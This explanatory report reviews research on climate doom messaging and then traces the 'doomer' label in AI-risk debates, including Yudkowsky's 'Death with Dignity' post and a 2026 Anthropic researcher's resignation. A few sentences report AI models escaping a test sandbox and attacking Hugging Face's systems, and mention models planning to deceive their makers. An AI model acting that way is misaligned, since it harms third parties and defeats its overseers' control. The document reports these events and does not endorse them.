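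Climate communicators can also get people's attention without frightening them. In the same experiment, asking people to explain why climate headlines mattered to someone they knew raised their willingness to share news by about 16%, without reducing their intentions to act. This effect was at least as large as that of the doom message in the 63-country experiment, though the two studies measured sharing differently.

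### Does fear need efficacy?

In Kim Witte's model, a threat moves people to act only if they also believe they can do something effective about it. The bad-future exercise seems to contradict this, because it strengthened people's intentions to act without making them think their actions would achieve more. In other exercises, people who learned how much various actions would cut emissions, or how to reduce their carbon footprints, thought the actions would achieve more but did not plan to do more. Sinclair and colleagues suggest that changing beliefs about impact and efficacy may be neither necessary nor sufficient for motivating action.

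This is less of a problem for Witte's model than it first appears, because the model concerns how much efficacy people have, not whether a message adds to it. Suppose that two villages lie below a failing dam. In one, everybody already knows the path to high ground, so a siren alone is enough to make them run. In the other, nobody knows the path, so they need directions as well.

The participants in this experiment were more like the first village. They accepted that people are changing the climate, and the researchers asked them about actions that an earlier group had rated as feasible. The exercise presented the bad future as preventable, so it was somewhat reassuring even if it didn't raise anyone's ratings of particular actions.

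Perceived impact is also only part of efficacy. Participants rated what would happen if many people acted. Someone may be sure that a hundred million vegans would do a great deal of good but doubt that there will ever be that many, and so have high perceived impact but little hope.

The result does count against a stricter rule, that a frightening message must also persuade people that action works. It also fits the simpler model from health research, in which threat and efficacy each add to a message's effect. To choose between the two models, researchers would have to frighten people who have little faith in any remedy, which none of these experiments did. Researchers could tell one group that a disaster is preventable and another that it is not, and see whether fear still helps in the second group.

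A larger American experiment seems to favour cheerful messages. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 messages and exercises on 31,324 people. The most consistently successful one described campaigns that had worked and the happiness and friendships people gain by joining in. It raised public advocacy, such as signing up for newsletters and promising to attend marches, by 10 percentage points and political advocacy by 6. A message that combined the threat of hurricanes and droughts with an appeal to justice and possible solutions did less well.

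Goldwert and colleagues take this as support for combining efficacy with positive emotion. Their follow-up studies suggest that both contributed to the result and that neither worked as well alone. But comparing the cheerful message with the threatening one doesn't isolate the effect of fear, because the cheerful message also gave examples of successful campaigns, while the threatening one dwelt on the unfairness of who would suffer.

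The researchers also recorded two kinds of real behaviour: donating to an environmental organisation, and writing a letter, which the researchers delivered to the participant's political representative. The most effective message for each behaviour described a threat. The message that raised donations most warned that pollution was spoiling America's sacred landscapes and urged people to fight it "before it is too late". The one that produced the most letters presented climate change as a threat to the American way of life, and a similar message had increased effort in the clicking task. Both messages also appealed to national pride, so fear may not explain their effect. Still, campaigners who avoided every mention of threat would lose some of the most effective messages.

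### From intentions to action

In a letter, *Expressing intentions is not climate action*, Fabian Dablander and three colleagues objected that the imagination exercises had changed only what people said they would do. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Dablander et al*, agreed that they had not measured behaviour but defended intentions as a useful guide to it, citing reviews that put the correlation between the two at 0.43 to 0.51. That correlation is substantial, but squaring it shows that intentions account for only about 18% to 26% of the variation in what people do.

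Dablander and his colleagues pointed out that many people who intend to join protests or civil disobedience never do. The reply was that such actions are unusually difficult and risky, and that intentions better predict easier actions, such as eating less meat. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it helps less in the dispute over doomism, because Mann worries about people dropping out of campaigns, which are among the harder things to join.

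In another study discussed in the exchange, co-written by one of Dablander's colleagues, a video strengthened people's belief that they could make a difference but did not make them more active. Sinclair and colleagues point out that the video did not raise intentions either, so the study does not show a gap between intentions and behaviour. It does suggest that telling people they can make a difference is not always enough to get them to try.

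Their own experiment could have supplied a little evidence about behaviour, since participants could open and sign real petitions, but a programming error lost some of the records. Goldwert and colleagues contacted participants again two weeks later to see whether the effects had lasted, but only a quarter replied, which was too few to tell.

Older field studies give another reason not to expect too much of any message. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change after adjusting*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 studies of attempts to change individual and household behaviour without offering money, such as by giving people information about energy use or comparing them with others. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, so a simple average of published results is usually too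 high. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated the average effect at zero. When they left out the part of the correction that deals with exaggerated results from small studies, the evidence was inconclusive.

Those studies were not about fear. But if most kinds of brief messages hardly change what people do at home, one alarming article is unlikely to make many people take up activism or give it up. Years of alarming articles might have a larger effect, which half-hour experiments can't measure.

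### Reactions among sceptics

Sinclair and colleagues recruited only people who said they believed in climate change, then excluded those who denied that it was happening or that humans were causing it. W. W. Loh and D. Ren warned that exercises that worked on believers might backfire on deniers. In *Reply to Loh and Ren*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) put the people they had excluded for their beliefs back into the data and reanalyzed it.

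Among people who called themselves very conservative, imagining themselves in the bad future raised intentions by an estimated 0.31 standard deviations. Among people who strongly doubted climate change, the estimate was 0.14, which was too uncertain to tell apart from zero. The letter to a child, which had worked almost as well on believers, had an estimated effect of −0.02 on doubters. No exercise significantly reduced intentions in either group.

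This is mildly reassuring, but the data contained few strong doubters. The researchers fitted straight lines to everybody's answers and read off the values at the sceptical end. If only firm sceptics turn against a message, a line fitted mainly to believers' answers could miss the backlash. Sinclair and colleagues report that they have since replicated some of their results in nationally representative samples that included deniers, again without a backlash, but they don't specify which exercises they repeated.

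The 63-country experiment did find a backlash, but it measured support for policies, not personal plans, and its participants read an alarming text instead of imagining a scene of their own. Someone who resents a writer for trying to frighten him into supporting a carbon tax might still be willing to imagine his own street under water and decide to drive less.

### Headlines that feel manipulative

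*Psychological inoculation against climate doom* (O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden, 2026), a British experiment, tested whether people could learn to recognise headlines that play on their emotions. About half of the 521 participants watched a short video that warned them about emotional manipulation and gave mild examples, such as replacing "climate crisis" with "climate apocalypse". Some of doomism's critics hope to use this technique, called inoculation, against arguments for delaying climate action. The other participants watched a drawing video.

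Everyone then scrolled through a mock social media feed with four doom headlines, four ordinary climate headlines and four on other subjects. Afterwards they rated how manipulative each climate headline was, from 1 to 7. They also reported how often they intended to do each of nine things that reduce their own emissions, from 1 (never) to 5 (always).

| Average per person | Drawing video | Inoculation video |
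|---|---|---|
| Perceived manipulation, ordinary climate headlines | 3.31 | 3.33 |
| Perceived manipulation, doom headlines | 4.40 | 5.34 |
| Doom headlines disliked (out of 4) | 0.61 | 1.08 |
| Doom headlines flagged (out of 4) | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Doom headlines shared (out of 4) | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Intentions to reduce emissions | 3.28 | 3.32 |

The inoculation video made people more suspicious of doom headlines but did not change their opinion of ordinary ones. O'Boyle and colleagues defined climate doom as extreme portrayals of climate change, which covers alarming messages as well as hopeless ones. The study does not establish whether the suspicion was deserved, because it asked whether headlines were manipulative, not whether they were true. An accurate headline about a catastrophe could therefore score badly.

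They also found that people who thought the doom headlines more manipulative intended to do less. Each extra point of perceived manipulation was associated with a drop of 0.13 in intentions. They conclude from this that doom messaging may undermine intentions and that campaigners should reconsider using it.

Their own figures make the conclusion doubtful. The inoculation video raised perceived manipulation by 0.94 points, from 4.40 to 5.34. If feeling manipulated lowers people's intentions to act, that increase should have lowered them by about 0.12 (0.94 × 0.13). Instead, the inoculated group's intentions were 0.04 higher. Chance is unlikely to have hidden the expected fall because, given the spread of the answers and the size of the groups, the video's true effect on intentions probably lies between a fall of 0.07 and a rise of 0.15.

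Some other factor, most obviously politics, may make people both feel manipulated and do less, without one causing the other. Among people who saw the drawing video, those on the right rated even ordinary climate headlines at 4.00 for manipulation, compared with 2.71 on the left. People who distrust all climate news are probably less inclined to cut their emissions, whatever the headline.

Alternatively, feeling manipulated does put people off, but the video made up for it, perhaps by making the headlines less depressing. One of the study's results might seem to support this. Among people who felt equally manipulated, those who had seen the inoculation video scored 0.12 higher on intentions, though the difference fell just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.08).

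But the same gap would appear if suspicion were only a symptom of hostility to climate action. Someone who rates a doom headline at 5 without prompting is probably fairly hostile, whereas someone who gives it the same rating after a video about manipulation may only have learned what to look for. The second person will tend to have better intentions even if the video did nothing to improve them.

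Under either explanation, the experiment can't show whether doom headlines do harm, because everyone in it saw them. To find out, researchers would need another group whose feed contained only ordinary headlines, and preferably a record of what people in both groups did in the following weeks.

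## How many people despair about the climate, and do they stop acting?

In December 2025 YouGov found that 9% of Americans thought it was already too late to avoid the worst effects of climate change. YouGov's *Environment and Climate Change* (2026) put the figure at 7% by June 2026. But *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2025), a joint survey by Yale and George Mason universities, found that 16% thought it was too late to do anything about global warming, while 60% disagreed and 18% didn't know. These results are hard to reconcile, because someone who believes that nothing can be done would normally also believe that the worst can't be avoided, so the 16% ought to be the lower figure.

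### Three ways to ask whether it is too late

Much of the gap probably comes from differences between the questions. Ipsos asked people in 31 countries a third version for *People and Climate Change* (2026), and Americans agreed with it even more often.

| Pollster | Statement | How people answered | Americans who chose it or agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, June 2026 | "It is already too late to avoid the worst effects of climate change" | Picked one of six answers | 7% |
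| Leiserowitz and colleagues, May 2025 | "It's already too late to do anything about global warming" | Agreed or disagreed, strongly or somewhat, or didn't know | 16% |
| Ipsos, early 2026 | It is "beyond our control – it's too late to do anything about it" | Agreed or disagreed | 21% |

YouGov asked, "Which of the following comes closest to your view?" Besides "too late", people could say that the worst was still avoidable with "a drastic change" in the steps taken (41% in June 2026), that current steps would be enough (18%), that no steps were necessary (9%), that the climate was not changing (7%), or that they weren't sure (17%). A gloomy person who isn't certain of disaster will probably choose "drastic change". In the Yale and George Mason survey, the same person sees only one statement and can "somewhat" agree with it, as 13% of Americans did. Only 3% agreed strongly. Some people also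 tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them.

People who aren't despairing may also agree with the Yale and Ipsos statements. In the 2025 survey, 28% of Americans thought global warming had mostly natural causes. They may agree that it's too late to do anything because they think nobody could ever have done anything, and they may not be worried. The words "beyond our control" in the Ipsos version describe their opinion exactly, while YouGov's list gives them other answers, such as that no steps are necessary.

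The pollsters also found their participants differently. YouGov uses volunteers, while Leiserowitz and colleagues use a panel recruited at random. To find out how much the wording matters, a pollster would have to split one sample at random and ask each group a different version of the question.

Across the 31 countries, an average of 25% agreed with the Ipsos statement and 48% disagreed. Agreement ranged from 17% in Britain and Canada to 62% in India. India and Japan were the only countries where more people agreed than disagreed.

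The Yale and George Mason surveys kept the same wording, which makes changes over time easier to interpret. The share of Americans who thought it was too late was 14% in November 2013 and 12% in November 2019, according to the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2023). The 2013 question went to a slightly narrower group, but the figures show no sign that David Wallace-Wells's magazine story or the twelve-year slogan persuaded large numbers of people to give up hope. The share was 17% in April 2022, according to the center's *Fatalism* (2022), so the 16% in 2025 was not a new peak.

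### "Humanity is doomed"

The best-known survey of climate despair seems to contradict these low figures. In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues asked 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries about climate change, and 56% said it made them think humanity is doomed.

It is disturbing that more than half of a large group of young people called humanity doomed, but people can say that without meaning that nothing can be done. The answer also doesn't show whether they had stopped recycling, voting or protesting. On a narrower question in YouGov's *Climate Change* (2025), 9% of American adults under 30 thought it was too late to avoid the worst effects, compared with 11% of all adults, which gives no sign that young Americans are unusually fatalistic.

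Many people have very dark expectations or feel hopeless about the climate without thinking it is too late. In June 2026, 26% of Americans told YouGov that climate change was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction. Even if everyone who chose "too late" was among them, nearly three-quarters of that group, or 19% of Americans, did not choose it. In the 2025 Yale and George Mason survey, 34% of Americans felt hopeless about global warming, about twice as many as agreed that it was too late.

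The gap is wider when pollsters ask what governments will do. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,524 adults, in which 62% said countries would not avoid the worst impacts, up nine points from 2022. Among Democrats, 69% thought countries would not do enough, a rise of 18 points, yet 87% wanted the United States to do more. If both figures describe the same group, at least 56% of Democrats held both views (69 + 87 − 100), so at least four in five of the pessimistic Democrats still wanted stronger policies.

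### Fatalism and anxiety

In 2013 researchers used two of the Yale and George Mason surveys to test whether this distinction matters for action. First they asked people who accepted that global warming was happening what made them doubt that humanity could reduce it. A quarter of those who replied said people don't care enough or won't change, and 18% blamed greed or money. Only 6% said it was too late.

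The researchers then turned the replies into statements and asked 1,310 people how far they agreed. They called doubt about whether people will act "constructive" and doubt about whether people can do anything "fatalistic". Constructive hope meant expecting people to solve the problem, while false hope meant expecting nature or technology to solve it without them. The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between each attitude and two kinds of engagement.

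| Attitude | Intention to take political action | Support for climate policies |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Constructive doubt | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| False hope | −0.43 | −0.44 |
| Fatalistic doubt | −0.43 | −0.40 |

Fatalists were much less willing than average to sign petitions or write to officials, which supports Michael Mann's view that fatalism and inaction go together. People who doubted that others would act were slightly more willing than average to do these things, which suggests that campaigners need not hide their doubts about politicians.

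But the fatalism score is a poor measure of despair. It combined four statements, including that it's already too late and that humans can't affect the climate because "you can't fight Mother Nature". Fatalistic doubt also correlated strongly with false hope (0.64), so many of these "fatalists" seem to have been relaxed people who expected nature to take care of things. People who despair because they think the climate is past saving may behave quite differently, but the combined score doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

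Mayer and Smith (2019), in *Unstoppable climate change?*, studied fatalism in many more countries, using two surveys covering over 50,000 people in 48 nations. People who thought climate change was unstoppable were less likely to have changed their behaviour and less willing to pay to address the problem. The pattern therefore isn't peculiar to America, although people who think climate change is natural might also agree that it is "unstoppable" or "beyond our control".

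People who are anxious about the environment, by contrast, tend to do more to protect it. *How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* (2026), by researchers in Rome, pooled 20 studies of 34,206 people and found an average correlation of 0.24 between anxiety and action. The correlation was 0.36 for public action, such as activism, and 0.22 for private habits, such as recycling. These correlations are modest, and even for public action, anxiety accounts for only about 13% of the differences between people. Results also varied so much between studies that the researchers would expect the true correlation in a new setting to fall anywhere from −0.22 to 0.61, so anxiety could go with less action in some groups.

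A larger analysis by Clara Kühner and colleagues, described in Carbon Brief's *What is 'climate anxiety'?*, also found that people who are anxious about the climate take more climate action but have lower wellbeing. It drew on 94 studies of 170,000 people in 27 countries (Giving Compass). Nearly three-quarters of the studies came from the Global North. Kühner's team warns in idw's *Study* (2025) that anxiety may have different consequences in poorer regions, where climate change will probably do more damage.

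Young people are more anxious about the climate than older people, but there is little sign that anxiety stops them from acting. In *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action*, British researchers found that anxious people were more likely to be activists and to change their private habits, and that this held across age groups. *Hope and Fear* found that activism among older adolescents in northern California rose with both positive and negative feelings about the climate.

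These findings are weaker evidence about despair than they may seem, because anxious people, unlike fatalists, usually think the outcome is still open. The widely used Climate Anxiety Scale also mixes distress with motivation to act, which is covered by one of its four parts, "behavioral engagement". *Climate anxiety, pro-environmental behavior, and perceived barriers in university students* analyzed data on American students and found that this part clearly predicted what they did. The parts that measure distress, such as trouble thinking or functioning, had weaker links to action that depended on the statistical model. If a study adds all four parts together, any link it finds between anxiety and action will be partly due to counting the wish to act as anxiety.

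### Which comes first?

Even a perfect measure of despair would not show whether despair affects how much people do about the climate or the reverse. An activist may despair because she has spent ten years reading climate reports and losing campaigns, in which case a survey will find despair among the most active people. A man who never wanted to give up flying may say it's too late as an excuse for a choice he had already made. Some of the people in Mayer and Smith's data who were unwilling to pay may also have been making excuses, since anyone who dislikes a new tax has a motive to call it pointless.

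How much people care can also distort the comparison. Imagine 100 people who care a lot about the climate and 100 who care little, and suppose that in both groups despair makes people less active:

| Group | Despairing people who are active | Other people who are active |
|---|---|---|
| Care a lot | 20 of 50 (40%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Care little | 0 of 10 (0%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 60 (33%) | 39 of 140 (28%) |

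In this invented town, despair does the harm Mann fears, but a pollster who surveyed everyone would find despairing people more active than the rest, because people who care a lot are more likely both to despair and to act. The positive correlations between climate anxiety and action could hide some harm in the same way.

Studies that follow the same people over time can help show whether anxiety leads to action or the reverse. The Rome researchers cite one by Pavani and colleagues, in which more anxious people later did somewhat more for the environment, even after allowing for what they had been doing before. The effect was small (a standardised coefficient of 0.15), and some other change in people's lives could have raised both anxiety and action. Still, the result makes it less likely that activism simply causes anxiety. A similar study of people who come to believe it is too late would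 be more useful for judging doomism, especially if it began while they were still campaigning. The randomised experiments on frightening messages can show which causes which, but they used threats that people could still do something about.

### Silence and inattention

Too few Americans despair about the climate to explain most of the country's inaction. In June 2026, 74% of Americans told YouGov that they did no advocacy related to climate change. Even if all of the 7% who thought it was too late would otherwise have been advocates, their despair would account for less than a tenth of those who did none. Using the 16% from the Yale and George Mason survey instead would raise that share to about a fifth.

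Mann could reply that these are the people who matter. Only 18% of Americans said they did any climate advocacy, so on the same extreme assumption, winning back the 7% would increase the number of advocates by almost two-fifths. Losses that hardly show up in a national poll can hurt a small movement. But some of the 7% are surely advocates already, and many others would never have become one.

Americans are much more likely to stay silent about global warming than to despair about it. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2026) found in April 2026 that 69% of Americans rarely or never discuss global warming with family and friends, although 66% are at least somewhat worried about it. So at least 35% of Americans (69 + 66 − 100) are worried but rarely or never discuss it, which is more than half of those who are worried.

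Americans are also hearing less about global warming. In 2026, 39% said they heard about it in the media at least once a month, down from a peak of 57% a few years earlier. The share who heard people they know talk about it that often fell from 25% to 17%. This may help explain why people underestimate how many others support climate action. Some people may also forget about the climate because they have more immediate worries, such as rent and hospital bills.

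The timing fits inattention better than despair. Between 2021 and 2026, the share of people who agreed that individuals who fail to act are failing future generations fell in all 26 countries Ipsos compared, by 7 to 29 points. Ipsos attributes the change partly to exhaustion and a growing sense of powerlessness. But in the United States, at least, fatalism did not grow over most of that period, and neither did the belief that one person's actions make no difference. In late 2023, 47% of Americans held that belief, according to the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's *Climate Change in the American Mind*, and in 2025, 44% did. The belief is close to the truth about one household's emissions, and someone who holds it can still vote for a carbon tax.

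Coinciding trends don't prove that silence causes inaction. Prices and wars have also drawn people's attention since 2021, and people who do nothing about the climate have less to say about it. Some silence may even come from despair, since in Kim Witte's model of fear appeals, people who feel threatened and helpless avoid the subject.

Lohani, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *From eco-consciousness to apathy*, asked 566 Americans about nearly 60 ways of coping with climate change and looked for answers that went together. Doom, the sense that the problem is too big for anyone's efforts to matter, formed a different group from apathy, which includes indifference and disbelief, and from withdrawal, which includes avoiding the news. A person can score high on more than one. The researchers regard all three as bad for climate action but say this needs further study.

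Boredom is another possibility. Petrescu-Mag, Petrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Climate change boredom*, surveyed a representative sample of Romanians and found that those who were bored with climate change had weaker intentions to act on it. This is another correlation, and it concerns intentions rather than actions. The researchers suggest that boredom may come from hearing the same message too often, but also that people may lose interest to cope with anxiety or helplessness. A record of what people read would not show whether they skipped a climate headline because they had heard too much or because they had lost hope.

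## How did people who warn about AI come to be called doomers?

The word "doomer" is older than the debate about AI. In the 2000s it described people who expected civilisation to collapse when oil ran short. In 2018 it became the name of an internet cartoon of a gloomy young man with a cigarette who has stopped trying.

In the AI debate, "doomer" spread along with p(doom), which began as half-joking shorthand among people who discussed AI risk online and was common in those circles by 2022. In 2023, after ChatGPT had brought AI to public attention, journalists began asking people for their p(doom). Lina Khan, who then ran the US Federal Trade Commission, gave hers as 15%, explaining that she was an optimist. That July, a *New York Times* profile called the AI company Anthropic "the white-hot center of AI doomerism". Newton (2026) recalls that line in *The AI safety vibe shift* as typical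 of how people used to make fun of the company.

Investors soon used the word against people who warned about AI. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* that experts on AI safety are "paid to be doomers". But a week earlier the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their companies stood to earn far more from building AI than any safety researcher could earn by warning about it. Andreessen argued that such executives wanted regulations that would shut out their competitors.

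American officials and other executives later used the word too. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, posted that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" because no company had suddenly pulled far ahead of the others. He applied the word to people who had predicted a rapid leap in AI, whether or not they thought anyone could prevent it. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, complained in January 2026 that respected people had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative".

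Some people who are called doomers have adopted the word. Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who expects AI to kill everyone unless governments stop it, calls his podcast *Doom Debates* and asks his guests for their p(doom). Others resent it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a 2025 interview that he got very angry when people called him a doomer who wanted to slow things down. His father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he felt he understood the harm of delay.

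Many of the people given this label started out as optimists about technology. *The AI Doomers* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, traces them to the Extropians, a movement of the 1980s and 1990s whose members expected technology to free people from ageing and other limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI at first wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but changed his mind when he concluded that nobody knew how to control it.

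### "Death with Dignity"

The nearest thing to fatalism in this debate is Yudkowsky's post of 1 April 2022, *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and wasn't even going to try very hard. Since he believed survival was out of reach, he said people should help humanity to "die with slightly more dignity". He went through the main research programmes, including his own institute's, and explained why he expected each to fail. He thought that even if researchers found signs that a model was planning to deceive its makers, managers would carry on because the signs were uncertain and rival companies were close behind.

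Yudkowsky's words up to that point were a purer statement of doom than anything in David Wallace-Wells's magazine story about the climate. But he then asked whether dying with dignity meant accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight, and answered, "Don't be ridiculous." He had defined dignity as whatever improves humanity's chances, and giving up would not improve them.

Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. If the chance of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and each doubling of the odds earns one unit of dignity. Raising the chance from 50% to about 67% doubles the odds, from 1 to 2. Raising it from 0.1% to about 0.2% also doubles them and earns the same credit, although the first improvement is more than 160 times as large in percentage points. He joked that a project might double humanity's chances from 0% to 0%.

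The measure was meant to make hopeless-looking work feel worthwhile, and it does. It would be a bad guide for someone choosing between those two improvements, who ought to choose the first. But people who think the chance of survival is tiny can't make the first improvement, and they need motivation to work on the second.

Yudkowsky also advised researchers to keep working on alignment and to be honest about how badly it was going. He told them not to assume a lucky break just because their plan needed one, since someone who makes several such assumptions is soon planning for an imaginary world. He told readers not to run through the streets wailing, and he warned them against desperate or unethical schemes, which he expected to make matters worse.

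He ended the post by asking whether it was all an April Fool's joke. He answered that of course it was, but then suggested that readers had to decide for themselves which world they lived in. Most took the pessimism as sincere. The post therefore comes close to declaring catastrophe certain, while telling people to keep trying to prevent it. Jem Bendell's readers in Extinction Rebellion combined despair and action in a similar way.

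### From dignity to a treaty

Within a year, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems, in a March 2023 article in *Time* magazine. He wanted countries to be willing to bomb a data centre that violated the halt. He also wanted nuclear powers to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent extinction, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

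His despair about research was one reason for this change. In early 2024 MIRI announced that it would put most of its effort into policy and public communication, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. If researchers couldn't make superintelligence safe, somebody would have to stop companies from building it.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made that case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Soares did about half the work of turning Yudkowsky's long-winded and divisive style into a readable book. The title is alarming, but it begins with "if". The book asks for an international treaty that would:

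- gather the computing power needed for advanced AI into places that inspectors from several countries can monitor, with a limit on unmonitored chips as low as eight of the best from 2024
- ban the publication of research into more powerful and efficient AI methods
- allow the signatories to destroy a secret data centre by force if diplomacy fails.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare stopping superintelligence to avoiding nuclear war, which many people in the 1950s thought was inevitable. The last chapter of their book is called "Where There's Life, There's Hope". The notes to The Last Invention's *The AI Doomers* describe Soares and Connor Leahy, who founded an AI safety company, as arguing for stopping superintelligence "before it's too late", whereas a climate doomer would say it is already too late.

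Such a treaty may be impossible to get or enforce. One reader at Astral Codex Ten predicted that America and China would both sign and then build hidden data centres. Another answered that each country's spies would probably find the other's, even before any inspectors arrived. Yudkowsky's opponents can reject his treaty as unworkable or far too dangerous, but they can't fairly say he offers no remedy.

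### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. In seven posts he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people developing AI sincerely thought it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade.

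Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the commercial pressure on it, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, though he did not call it a sham. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He thought OpenAI's staff were not aware enough of what was at stake, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first".

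He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He left after only four months, two months before he would have received any shares, so he had no stake in Anthropic that would gain from exaggerating how powerful its technology was. He still had a stake in OpenAI. He had also seen less of Anthropic than "three years at both" might suggest.

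Coxon described what his colleagues believed, and several of them confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account. Marks added that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

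These replies are good evidence that fear of extinction is common among Anthropic's safety researchers, but weaker evidence that the fear is justified. Hubinger's 10% is his own judgement rather than a measurement, though other researchers have given similar estimates. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified a loss of human control.

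Such numbers sounded different to people hearing them for the first time. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compares Hubinger's estimate to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Inside an AI company, 10% can express great uncertainty, but most passengers who heard that figure would get off the plane.

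### Why this warning spread

Hubinger had been saying such things in public for years, and so had people much better known than Coxon. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril and reached about a million. Coxon's first post passed 150 million views within days. By 13 September it had 169 million, 28 times as many as Leike's, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

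Paddo, who blogs about software, credits the replies. Companies had met earlier resignations with silence, but this time senior people at Anthropic agreed in public, and one of them gave a number. Coxon himself credited the timing. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing had broken out of their sandbox, a sealed test environment, and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After that, fewer people needed persuading that an AI system could do something its makers had not asked for.

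Lichtenberg adds that the public had turned against the industry for other reasons. By early September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. He also describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible just because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's huge audience doesn't make him more likely to be right than Leike was.

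Coxon also had help. The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. He seems to have arranged this with the press, which is normal for someone who wants attention. That can't explain the scale of the response by itself, since many people brief a newspaper in advance and never get near 150 million views.

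### "Doom loop" and "Doomlord"

The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, dismissed the warning two days later at a defence industry conference. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that he thought it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop", and that markets, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce the harm. He seems to have meant that people's fears were feeding on one another, so he was accusing Coxon of alarmism rather than hopelessness. Michael was not neutral, because the Pentagon was in court with Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models, but he could still be right about extinction.

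David Sacks, who had once blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, now called Coxon a whistleblower and said that Anthropic must pause its planned stock-market listing until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. He may have been challenging Anthropic to act on its warnings about AI because he doubted that it believed them.

Parts of the press made fun of Coxon. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* suggested that his most famous line was best read aloud at a campfire with a torch under the chin. Gizmodo's first report, *The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All*, also joked but made a more serious point. Coxon had written that no other human activity was as dangerous, and the reporter offered greenhouse gas emissions and a war involving the world's largest nuclear arsenal as counterexamples.

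Other critics used "doomer" to explain Coxon's belief without having to refute it. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, the security researcher Nathan Hamiel (2026) wrote that Coxon was "huffing the fumes from the AI psychosis factory", and also applied the word "doomer" to Hubinger and to Yudkowsky and Soares. Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, thought the alarm was sincere but the story misleading. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) called Coxon a "long-time AGI doomer" who had joined the industry with his mind made up and then chosen when to raise the alarm.

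Goertzel's claim matters if it is true, because a man who becomes frightened by what he sees at work is a better witness than one who was already frightened when he started. But the claim does not affect the testimony of Hubinger, Marks and Benton, who still worked at Anthropic and had more to lose by agreeing.

Coxon rejected the label "doomer", telling *Time* it was "kind of insane" because the heads of the AI companies had said much the same in public. Their statements make it hard to use the word for a fringe, since it would have to include several of the people in charge, though they don't prove that he or the company heads are right.

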